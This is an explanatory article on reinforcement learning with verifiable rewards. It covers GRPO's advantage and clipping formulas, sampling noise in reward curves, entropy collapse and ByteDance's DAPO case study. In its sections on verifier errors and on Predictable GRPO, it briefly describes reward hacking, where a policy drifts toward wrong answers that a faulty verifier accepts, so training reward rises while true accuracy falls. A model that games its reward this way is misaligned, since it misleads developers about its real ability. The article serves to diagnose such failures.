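# Reward noise and unsteady reward curves when reasoning models are trained on verifier rewards

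## How a model is trained on right-or-wrong marks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using rewards decided by a computer program rather than a person. The model answers the same question several times, the program marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and training then makes the answers marked 1 more likely and the others less likely. Developers use RLVR mainly to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The usual subjects are mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a final number with an answer key or run code against tests. During training, developers plot the average mark against the number of training steps, which gives the reward curve. In a fair number of published runs, the curve wobbles, stalls early, peaks and falls, or drops almost to zero, instead of climbing and then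 levelling off as expected.

### The loop

A training run repeats one loop, often for a thousand steps or more. The model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to each possible response. At each step, the software draws a batch of prompts and samples several responses to each from the policy. Each sampled response is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The verifier, a program or model that marks responses, gives each rollout a 1 or a 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better or worse it scored than its group. Finally, the optimizer adjusts the model's weights, and the next step samples from the adjusted model.

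In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert reduces the last of these operations to a product of two factors: the direction to move the weights to make a token more likely, and a number for how good the outcome was. A positive number raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

*Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) illustrates the scale of a recent run on small mathematics models. Each step trains on 256 prompts with eight responses each, for a total of 2,048 responses. Math-Verify, a popular package for comparing mathematical answers, marks them. The optimizer processes 64 prompts at a time, making four updates per step, and the run lasts 1,000 steps.

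The mark applies to the whole response, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens in a false start that the model later corrected or in a mistake that happened to cancel out. The method relies on averaging over very many rollouts to separate useful habits from accidental ones.

### Where the method came from

Most of these runs use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to reduce the memory and compute needed for training. PPO, then the standard choice, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network's prediction with the group's average reward. The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a reward model, a network trained to score answers, rather than from a verifier.

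*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR later the same year. This open training recipe replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and zero otherwise. It used PPO and a training set of roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction following. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then combined GRPO with rule-based marks. Its model had to put mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as a box, where a rule could find them, and a compiler ran its competition code against test cases. Another rule-based reward, for keeping the working inside set tags, carried the same weight as the reward for correctness. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

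Developers still start from GRPO but usually modify it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a variant with several adjustments. The original version, called plain, vanilla or naive GRPO, remains a baseline, and most accounts of unsteady training use it as their point of comparison.

### From marks to advantages

GRPO computes the advantage of rollout i from its mark rᵢ and the marks of the whole group:

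Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If the verifier marks two rollouts right in a group of eight, the mean mark is 2/8 = 0.25. For marks of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(mean × (1 − mean)), which here is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general form. If a share p of the group is right, a right rollout gets +√((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). For a group of eight this yields:

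| Rollouts marked right | Advantage of a right rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a strong push. The size of the marks makes no difference because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so +1 and −1, or 10 and 0, would give the same table.

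The top and bottom rows, where all the marks in a group are equal, matter a good deal for reward curves. Each mark equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Sampling such a zero-gradient group takes as much compute as sampling any other. How often one occurs depends on how hard the question is for the current policy. If the eight rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of eight equal marks is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. That is below 1% when the policy gets the question right half the time, 10% when it succeeds a quarter of the time, and 85% when it succeeds 2% or 98% of the time. The policy therefore learns almost nothing from very hard questions at the start of a run, and if the run goes well, more and more questions become too easy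 to learn from.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight per rollout to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The gap between a right and a wrong rollout is 2.00 in an evenly split group but 3.02 in a group with a single success. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this weighting as a bias and removes the division, while Mroueh describes it more favorably, as adapting to how good the policy already is. Both readings fit the algebra. A lone mark in an otherwise uniform group has more influence than any other mark, whether or not it is correct.

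### The clipped objective

The advantages then enter the quantity that the optimizer tries to increase. For one prompt with G rollouts, *DeepSeekMath* defines it as

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ] − β KL }

where i runs over the rollouts, t runs over the tokens of a rollout, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i.

The importance ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Right after sampling, the two policies are identical, so the ratio is 1. It moves away from 1 once the optimizer makes further updates on the same batch, as it does three times per step in the 1,000-step run above. The ratio is only meaningful if both probabilities are computed the same way. *Tulu 3* turned off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, because the randomness would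 move ratios away from 1 even without any learning. In the worst case, clipping would then discard the entire gradient.

Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token from a right rollout that started at probability 0.10 stops raising the objective once its probability passes 0.12, and a token from a wrong rollout stops once its probability falls below 0.08. The limit works in only one direction, as Wolfe explains in *GRPO++*. If the probability of a token from a right rollout has dropped to 0.05, the term stays active and pushes it back up. Because all tokens share the same weights, an update meant for one can still carry another past its bound. *DeepSeek-R1* used a much larger ε of 10 in one stage of training, which allows an elevenfold increase and makes the lower bound unreachable. According to the same paper, a low value discards the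 gradients of many tokens, while a high one may make training unstable.

The objective then divides by response length, 1/|oᵢ|, which gives every rollout equal weight and so gives each token in a long rollout less. Each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets one tenth of the penalty that it would get in a wrong answer of 500 tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that this division favors short responses among the right ones and long responses among the wrong ones, and that it may cause some of the growth in response length that people had read as growing reasoning skill. The version of the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has one ratio per response and no such division, so two papers by the same company use the name GRPO for different formulas.

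The last term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy drifts from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the penalty's weight. β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Many later runs leave the penalty out. Liu and colleagues justify this by the penalty's original purpose, which was to keep the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate. They argue that a rule-based verifier is not limited in this way. That holds if the policy cannot find the verifier's mistakes, so dropping the penalty relies partly on the marking being accurate. *Tulu 3*, which also used rule-based marks, reports that weaker penalties usually went with lower average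 scores across its benchmarks, and it shows cases of over-optimization on prompts with formatting constraints.

### What a reward curve leaves out

Developers plot the training reward, the average mark that the verifier gives to the rollouts. This takes no extra work, since the marks already exist. But they care about the true reward, the average mark that an error-free verifier would give to the same rollouts. A normal run cannot show it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that an error-free verifier is often too expensive or technically impossible, so a cheaper one is used instead. They trained on sums of decimal numbers, where a computer can calculate the exact answer, and deliberately added errors to the verifier. This let them plot both rewards for the same run.

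Elsewhere the usual substitute is held-out accuracy, the share of right answers on questions kept out of training. The 1,000-step run above measures it every 50 steps. This substitute is imperfect because the questions differ from the training questions and another fallible checker marks the answers. Still, it often differs from the training reward in informative ways. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a large open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and attributed this to overfitting. The *Tulu 3* team chose its released models by their scores on a development set, and each was a checkpoint from before the end of the run.

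Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response marked right, such as a program with a bug that the tests do not exercise. A false negative is a right response marked wrong, such as "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". Because the advantage is relative, one incorrect mark changes every advantage in the group. Suppose the verifier passes one of the six wrong answers in the group of eight above. That answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29. The advantages of the two correct answers fall from +1.73 to +1.29, and those of the five remaining wrong answers fall to −0.77.

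Verifier errors can also make the training reward rise while the true reward falls. The training reward equals the true reward times the share of right responses that pass, plus the share of wrong responses times the rate at which those pass. If the true reward is 0.50 and the verifier rejects 10% of right responses and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the training reward is 0.475. If the policy then drifts toward a kind of wrong answer that the verifier often accepts, the true reward might drop to 0.30 while the acceptance rate for wrong responses climbs to 40%, which would raise the training reward to 0.55. These figures are invented, but experiments have produced the pattern. The danger was known from the start. *DeepSeekMath* observed that the training algorithms of the time relied completely on the reward signal, and that about 20% of the labels were wrong even in a dataset annotated by well-trained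 people.

Developers usually also watch the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens have probabilities of 50% each, and 0.06 when they have 99% and 1%. When entropy is very low, the rollouts in a group are nearly identical and tend to get the same mark, so more groups have zero gradient. Very high entropy often means the model is writing gibberish.

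Four terms describe what can happen to a run. Egashira and colleagues define three of them by comparison with clean training, which is the same run with an error-free verifier. The fourth appears in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error.

- In a delay, the true reward rises late but ends up about where clean training would have taken it.
- In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stalls below that level.
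- In a collapse, the true reward falls and does not recover.
- In a divergence, the training reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

All four refer to the true reward, so on an ordinary run a developer can only infer them from held-out accuracy. A divergence in particular looks like success on the training curve.

### Why a steady rise is the expected result

In theory, GRPO should raise a model's success rate. Mroueh analyzed an idealized version in which each round finds the best possible policy for the current advantages, with a KL penalty of weight β and no clipping. The success rate on a prompt after one round then depends only on the success rate before it, the reference policy's success rate and β. Over repeated rounds, it converges to a value provably higher than the reference policy's success rate. With β = 1 and a reference policy that is right a quarter of the time, the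 success rate is 0.77 after one round and settles near 0.81. A weaker penalty makes the final value higher. Mroueh also shows that an approximate optimizer stays close to this value as long as its errors are small.

Published runs improve less steadily than the proof suggests, and two of its limits may explain why. First, the proof holds for any binary mark, so it guarantees a rise only in the training reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. This can explain why the true reward stalls or falls while the training reward rises, but not why the training reward itself stalls or collapses. The suspected cause there is the second limit, that the proof idealizes training. Real runs estimate advantages from eight or sixteen rollouts, take a few small steps instead of finding an optimum, and use clipping.

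Such problems can arise without marking errors. *DAPO* reports that a plain GRPO run reached 30 points on AIME 2024, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same base model. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RLVR on a model with a trillion parameters, compares GRPO with two of its descendants, DAPO and CISPO, which strengthen the updates on improbable tokens. The base model, learning rate and data were held fixed, and only the way the algorithm computes its updates changed. CISPO raised the reward fastest and was the least stable, GRPO raised it slowest and was the most stable, and DAPO was between them on both measures.

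## Dips in a reward curve that do not mean a worse model

A reward curve can fall while the policy stays the same or improves. Each point is an average over one batch of rollouts, so it depends on the policy, the prompts in the batch, and chance. The optimizer can also overshoot and then recover. It makes sense to rule out these causes before looking for a fault in the verifier or the algorithm. The size of some of them can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

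### Sampling error

If a policy's success rate stays at exactly 0.5, a batch of 64 prompts with four rollouts each yields 256 rewards, each 0 or 1. If the rewards are independent, the standard error of their average (its typical distance from the true rate) is √(0.25/256) = 0.031. But rollouts for the same prompt usually have similar outcomes. In the extreme case, the policy solves each prompt either every time or never, so four rollouts give no more information than one, and the standard error is √(0.25/64) = 0.063.

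| Batch | Standard error, independent rollouts | Standard error, each prompt all right or all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 64 prompts × 4 rollouts | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 256 prompts × 8 rollouts | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| 512 prompts × 16 rollouts | 0.0055 | 0.022 |

The standard error of a real batch lies between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation between the rewards of two rollouts for the same prompt, the standard error for independent rollouts is multiplied by √(1 + (G−1)ρ) for groups of size G. With ρ = 0.5, the largest batch in the table has a standard error of 0.016. Because of this correlation, adding prompts steadies the curve more than adding rollouts per prompt.

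A dip is a difference between two points, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single point. With the smallest batch, an unchanging policy would show a drop of at least 0.10 from one step to the next about 12 to 130 times in 1,000 steps. With the largest batch, the expected number of such drops is less than one. Averaging ten neighboring steps cuts the standard error to about a third, but a real change then takes several steps to show.

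Some published runs use much smaller batches. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on a single GPU. On MATH, a set of competition problems, each step used only 12 to 20 rollouts, four for each of three to five prompts. Their reward also gave 8 points for a correct answer at the hardest level and 3 at the easiest, so two batches with the same number of correct answers could get quite different rewards. The smallest model's curve on MATH stayed flat or fluctuated, while all three models improved steadily on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

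Yadav and colleagues conclude that the hard problems exceed what small models can learn. But their GSM8K runs also had larger batches, a different reward and a higher learning rate, so comparing the two datasets does not isolate the effect of difficulty. Batch size cannot explain everything either. Small batches add noise that can hide a weak trend, but the 3-billion-parameter model had the smallest batches on MATH and its upward trend was still strong enough to show as a steady rise.

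### When the prompts change

A curriculum, which moves from easier to harder prompts during training, can lower the reward without any change in the weights. *MTSQL-R1* (2025), which trains models to turn conversations into database queries, sorts its training samples into three difficulty levels. The reward rose quickly on the first two levels, then became sparser on the hardest. If a developer plots such stages as one curve, the curve can drop where the level changes because the questions are harder.

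Task difficulty can also change continuously during training. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) starts from 128 problems that the base model failed in all 64 attempts, and puts part of a stronger model's solution in the prompt. After each success, the algorithm reveals less of the solution, which makes the task harder and holds the training reward down as the policy learns. With this method, the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine benchmarks rose from 36.8% to 47.3%.

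A new length cap can also make the reward fall suddenly, before the optimizer has made a single update. A response that hits the cap before giving its answer gets a 0, even if its reasoning was heading toward the right answer. In *DLER* (2025), which trains models to reason more briefly, all 16 rollouts initially got a 0 on nearly half of the prompts, mainly because the responses were too long.

The least obvious case arises when the software discards zero-gradient groups and samples replacements, a remedy known as dynamic sampling. If the developer then plots the average mark of the groups that remain, the curve can fall because the policy has improved. Take groups of 16 and equal numbers of two types of prompt. At first the policy succeeds on 60% of attempts at the easier type and 10% at the harder type, so the true mean is 35%. Nearly all the easier groups contain both right and wrong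 answers, but 18.5% of the harder groups (0.9¹⁶) are entirely wrong and drop out. The mean of the groups kept is

(0.600 + 0.100) / (1.000 + 0.815) ≈ 39%.

Later the policy succeeds on 100% of attempts at the easier prompts and 20% at the harder ones, so the true mean is 60%. The software discards every easier group, because all the answers in it are right, and the 2.8% of harder groups whose answers are all wrong. The mean of the remaining groups is 0.200/0.972 ≈ 21%. The plotted reward has therefore fallen by almost half, even though the policy has improved on both types of prompt. The cause is visible in the share of groups kept, which falls from 91% to 49%.

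With stricter filters, the reward curve shows almost nothing about the model's ability. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) keep only groups whose success rate lies between two thresholds, such as 0.25 and 0.75, and sample until the batch is full. They do this because a lower bound on how much a prompt can teach is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the success rate, and this peaks at p = 0.5. With those thresholds, the average reward of the kept groups must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 however good the policy becomes. They still report an average gain of 4.2 points across five mathematics benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model.

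*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, gives an example from a run of 200 updates. One variant drew fewer of the prompts that were already easy for the policy. Such prompts first appeared at update 69, when prompts began to repeat, and averaged 11.5 per batch from then on. The report attributes this variant's lower mean training reward, 0.701, to fewer easy prompts rather than to a worse policy.

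The remedy is to measure ability on prompts that the training procedure does not select. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which also selects questions by difficulty, therefore plots validation accuracy to track learning, and plots the mean reward and the share of zero-gradient groups to describe the selected questions. A developer without a validation set can at least plot the mean reward across all sampled groups, including those later discarded, provided the mix of prompts sampled stays the same.

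### The optimizer's own motion

In many kinds of machine learning, developers judge progress by the loss, which the optimizer minimizes. In GRPO the loss is the negative of the clipped objective, and it need not fall even in a successful run. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, give three reasons: clipping keeps the loss within a narrow band, the advantages in each group average zero however good the answers are, and every batch contains newly generated responses. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics in a run where the loss was zero on 70% of steps and the model learned from the rest.

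Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam recommend watching both the reward and the task completion rate instead. The reward alone was not enough when they trained a model to make slides. It kept rising after step 200, but by step 300 the model no longer completed any presentations.

The reward itself may also move up and down because of how optimizers work. Momentum adds a fraction μ of the previous update to the current one, so the weights keep moving for a while after the gradient has changed. In addition, the rollouts often come from a slightly older policy, so the correction arrives late. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, combine these effects in the equation for a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Let e be the expected reward minus the level at which it would settle. Then

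M ë + C ė + K e = √(D/G) ξ(t)

where ė is the rate at which e changes, ë is the rate at which ė changes, ξ(t) is random noise and D sets the noise's strength. The stiffness K is the strength of the pull back toward the settling level. The mass M makes the reward slow to change direction, and the damping C resists its motion. With learning rate η and a lag of τ steps between the policy that samples and the policy in training, the model gives

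M = [(1 + μ) + Kητ²] / 2η  and  C = [(1 − μ) − Kητ] / η.

More momentum or a longer lag raises the mass M and lowers the damping C. If C² is at least 4KM, the reward approaches its final level without overshooting. If C² is smaller, the reward oscillates around that level in shrinking waves, so a dip would be part of a run that is still settling. If Kητ exceeds 1 − μ, the damping is negative and the equation predicts growing waves. The group size G affects only the noise, whose variance is proportional to 1/G.

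The derivation assumes that one number, the expected reward, describes the whole policy. That assumption holds exactly for a simple policy that chooses among a fixed list of responses, but only approximately for a neural network. The equation also requires small steps and short lags, leaves out clipping, and applies only near the level where the reward settles.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the model on three language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K with groups of 4 and 16. They averaged the reward over two seeds (starting values for the random number generator) and fitted

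R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀)(1 + ωt)e^(−ωt)

by choosing the starting reward R₀, the final reward R∞ and the speed ω. The fit explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward (R² ≥ 0.91) for every model and group size.

This is weaker support for the oscillator model than it may seem. The fitted curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. It can never dip, so every dip counts as unexplained error. Many S-shaped curves with three adjustable numbers would probably fit about as well. The formula also describes the borderline case C² = 4KM, but Ghosh and colleagues place all their runs deep in the overdamped range, where C² is much larger. In that range, the model predicts a slow start of only about M/C steps, or roughly ten with the common momentum setting of 0.9 and little lag. With only two seeds per setting, it is also hard to tell how much the curve varies between runs.

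The oscillation was demonstrated only in a toy problem with eight possible responses. K measured 0.12 in a stable run, which with η = 0.30 and μ = 0.80 puts the threshold at a lag of 0.20/(0.12 × 0.30), or about 5.6 steps. At short lags the reward rose smoothly, at longer lags it overshot once, and at still longer lags it oscillated. The oscillations stayed bounded because the average reward cannot exceed that of the best response. Nobody has yet shown that this mechanism causes a dip in a language model's reward curve, though a straightforward test would be to lengthen the lag and check whether oscillations appear where the equation predicts.

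The more immediately useful part of *Predictable GRPO* is a set of additional measurements. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a reward curve conflates four failures, which other quantities can separate:

| Failure | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, where training reward improves without a matching gain on held-out questions | Held-out reward approaches its plateau more slowly than training reward |
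| Advantage degeneracy, where groups stop providing a signal | The share of zero-gradient groups climbs |
| Policy concentration, where the policy settles on a few responses | Entropy falls while the KL divergence from the reference policy rises |
| Instability of the optimizer | The size of the gradient and the largest importance ratio keep growing |

The runs showed no instability, as gradients stayed bounded and the largest importance ratios stayed between about 2.3 and 2.9. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the most concentration and the most zero-gradient groups. Two models with groups of 4 showed the pattern labeled reward hacking, but the evidence is weak because it relies on curves fitted to held-out measurements taken only every 100 steps. Several of those curves fitted poorly, and ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern.

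### Differences between runs and between evaluations

Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds can also finish at different levels. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains models to locate items on a computer screen, the seed controlled which 8,000 prompts the run used, their order, and the random choices in sampling rollouts. Three runs from identical starting weights ended 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points apart, depending on the benchmark.

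Averages over several benchmarks tend to vary by similar amounts. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds of 0.46 and 0.44 points for GRPO at two model sizes, on six mathematics benchmarks. *QLPO* (2026) reports 0.5 and 0.7 points for two models on five benchmarks, and *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.32 points for DAPO on 14 benchmarks. Other quantities can vary much more. In *QLPO*, the average response length of one GRPO-trained model was 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076.

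Differences of this size can reverse a comparison. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a modified GRPO led the original by 1.0 point in single-attempt accuracy on AIME with the main seed, but trailed it by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two. Its lead in the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts held for all three seeds.

Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, trained one configuration three times and found a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For normally distributed results, the 95% interval from three runs always extends from about half the estimated standard deviation to about six times it. *PRIOR* (2026) found a standard deviation of 1.08 points when GRPO started from one checkpoint and 0.19 from another. This suggests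 that the starting point affects how repeatable a run is, but if the true spreads were equal, chance would still produce a ratio at least this extreme about 6% of the time.

Verma calculates that detecting a true difference Δ between two methods with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ² runs per method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Verma's σ was about 5 points, so a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain needs 44, and a 2-point gain needs nearly 100. With a σ of 0.5 points, closer to that of the multi-benchmark averages above, about four runs per method would be enough to detect a 1-point gain. Applying this standard, Verma retracted an earlier claim, based on one seed, that a 4-bit version of a model matched the 16-bit version in quality.

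Held-out accuracy can also change when the model has not. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* reports scores from 33.90% to 40.11% for the same starting checkpoint, evaluated in separate launches before any training. The model always chose its most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. The paper attributes them to parallel computations that add numbers in varying order, and to the resulting changes in which parts of the network process a token. The highest and lowest scores differ by 22 of the 354 test records, enough to look like a substantial gain or loss from training.

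Small test sets add to the problem. Verma at first chose checkpoints of a search agent, a model that looks up information before answering, using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions and 41.7% on a set of real search queries. With 500 questions per dataset, the scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighboring checkpoints swapped ranks. A fall was to be expected because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

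The version of the agent that scored highest on the small test also scored highest on the large one. Its overall score is uncertain, since one evaluation with 500 questions per dataset gave 30.8% and a later one gave about 23.1%. That gap is wider than sampling error would normally produce, and Verma leaves it unresolved.

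## ByteDance's plain GRPO run on Qwen2.5-32B

In early 2025 many groups tried to reproduce the results of *DeepSeek-R1*, and several fell short. ByteDance and Tsinghua University made one such attempt with Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model with 32 billion parameters. Their plain GRPO run reached only 30 points on AIME 2024, against DeepSeek's 47 with the same model. *DAPO*, the team's March 2025 report, attributes the shortfall to entropy collapse (an early fall of the policy's entropy to a very low level), reward noise and unstable training. It then presents a corrected algorithm, Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), which reached 50 points in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run.

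The 17-point gap is a rough measure of GRPO's flaws. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper omitted critical training details, so the two runs may have differed in much more than the algorithm. The rise from 30 to 50 within ByteDance's own system is better evidence, because the team changed the method but kept the same model.

### Setup and symptoms

Each sampling round drew 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 8,192. The optimizer split these rollouts into 16 mini-batches and made one update on each, so the last update of a round used text from a policy 15 updates old. Responses could be up to 20,480 tokens long.

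To prevent marking errors, the team also used a language model to rewrite the questions so that their answers were whole numbers. Answers to competition problems often contain fractions or roots, which rule-based checkers parse unreliably. For example, one problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. The rewritten version says the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The dataset has about 17,000 prompts. With whole-number answers, the reward noise the team diagnosed came mainly from responses that hit the length limit.

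In most of the team's experiments, the training reward rose fairly steadily, and changing the settings did not make it swing or fall much. But its final value was a poor guide to validation accuracy. The problems appeared instead in AIME accuracy, entropy and response length. The run was closer to a plateau than a collapse, because the policy improved but stopped well below the level the same model reached with better training.

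### Clipping and the loss of entropy

In the team's first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical. *DAPO* attributes this to the upper clipping bound. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that would raise it further. For a token at 0.9, the bound is 1.08, so clipping never limits its rise. The tokens that did hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. Clipping therefore mainly slows the rise of unlikely tokens, including those that start a new line of reasoning.

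The remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper bound to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2, since a looser lower bound would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one sampling round, instead of 0.012. If its probability keeps growing as fast as the bound allows, it reaches 0.5 in 16 rounds, compared with 22 under the old bound. With Clip-Higher, the policy kept more of its entropy and AIME accuracy improved. In later experiments, the team found that a slow rise in entropy accompanied better performance.

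Clipping is only part of the explanation, because reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy anyway. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and how much training raises its score. In methods like GRPO, that increase is proportional to the token's advantage, so entropy falls when training rewards tokens the policy already favors and rises when it rewards improbable ones. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout their runs, so entropy kept falling.

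Cui and colleagues also found that, in runs with no measure to protect entropy, benchmark performance R and entropy H follow

R = −a·e^H + b

where a and b are fitted constants. The quantity e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, so it works as an effective number of options. Each reduction in that number brings a proportional gain in performance, until at H = 0 only one option remains and performance reaches its ceiling, b − a. A policy that starts at H = 1, with 2.7 effective options, has made 94% of its possible gain by the time H reaches 0.1.

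This fits ByteDance's account of a run that stalls early, but the equation alone cannot show what caused the stall. Low entropy may stop a policy from learning, but a policy may also lose entropy because it has learned which answers are right. In DAPO's own run, accuracy rose while entropy drifted upward, which does not match the equation.

Experiments that change entropy directly are more informative. Cui and colleagues restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. This improved on GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, according to the method's *Recipe* page in the documentation of verl, the open-source training library that ByteDance also used. The larger model gained 15.0% on AIME 2024. These results support the idea that plain GRPO loses entropy too fast on Qwen2.5-32B. Losing entropy may also harm more than exploration. *Revisiting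 Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less well.

The evidence for Clip-Higher is mixed. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested popular modifications one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both base models and aligned models, which had already received further training. Raising the upper clipping bound slowed the loss of entropy in the aligned models and improved their accuracy, but it barely changed entropy in the base models and reduced their accuracy. ByteDance started from a base model, so this result counts against clipping as a main cause of its trouble.

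The two setups seem to differ, though, in the number of updates per round. ByteDance made 16, while the Qwen3 runs put all 1,024 rollouts of a round into one global batch, which suggests a single update. This matters because clipping affects a token only after its probability has moved, and in the Qwen3 base models the clipping rate was only about 0.003. The Qwen3 experiments also partly support ByteDance's explanation. With the bound at 0.2, clipping mostly affected connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often introduce a new step. With the bound at 0.28, it shifted to words such as "is" and "the".

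### Groups that agree, or nearly agree

ByteDance also found that the number of prompts with all 16 answers correct kept growing during training. These groups have zero gradient, so the number of prompts the policy learned from kept shrinking. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate how common zero-gradient groups are from the recorded success rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset. With groups of eight, 44% would be all correct or all wrong. At that rate, about 287 of 512 prompts contribute to an update. The useful part of the average gradient shrinks to 56% of its former size, and the ratio of noise to useful gradient rises by about a third.

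DAPO's remedy, dynamic sampling, is to keep generating responses until the batch contains 512 groups that each include both correct and incorrect answers. The extra sampling did not slow ByteDance's training much, because a few very long responses usually determine how long a round takes, and the run needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, turns the share of zero-gradient groups into a warning signal. Its Advantage Collapse Rate is the share of groups in a batch whose marks have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold, usually 10⁻⁶. Under GRPO the average rate ranged from 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model to 45% for one with 0.5 billion. Across 245 configurations, the mean rate over the first 100 steps predicted final accuracy on 500 MATH problems:

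final accuracy (%) = 51.4 − 29.6 × early collapse rate

The fit explains 62% of the variation (R² = 0.617). Much of this may reflect model size, because the 245 configurations span five sizes, and larger models tend to have fewer zero-gradient groups and higher accuracy. When only group size varied, the link between the zero-gradient rate and accuracy was weak. Groups of two gave 51.0% accuracy and a rate of 0.52, but for groups of three to eight, accuracy stayed between 57.0% and 59.6% while the rate ranged from 0.15 to 0.34. The measure seems most useful for identifying runs in which most groups produce no gradient.

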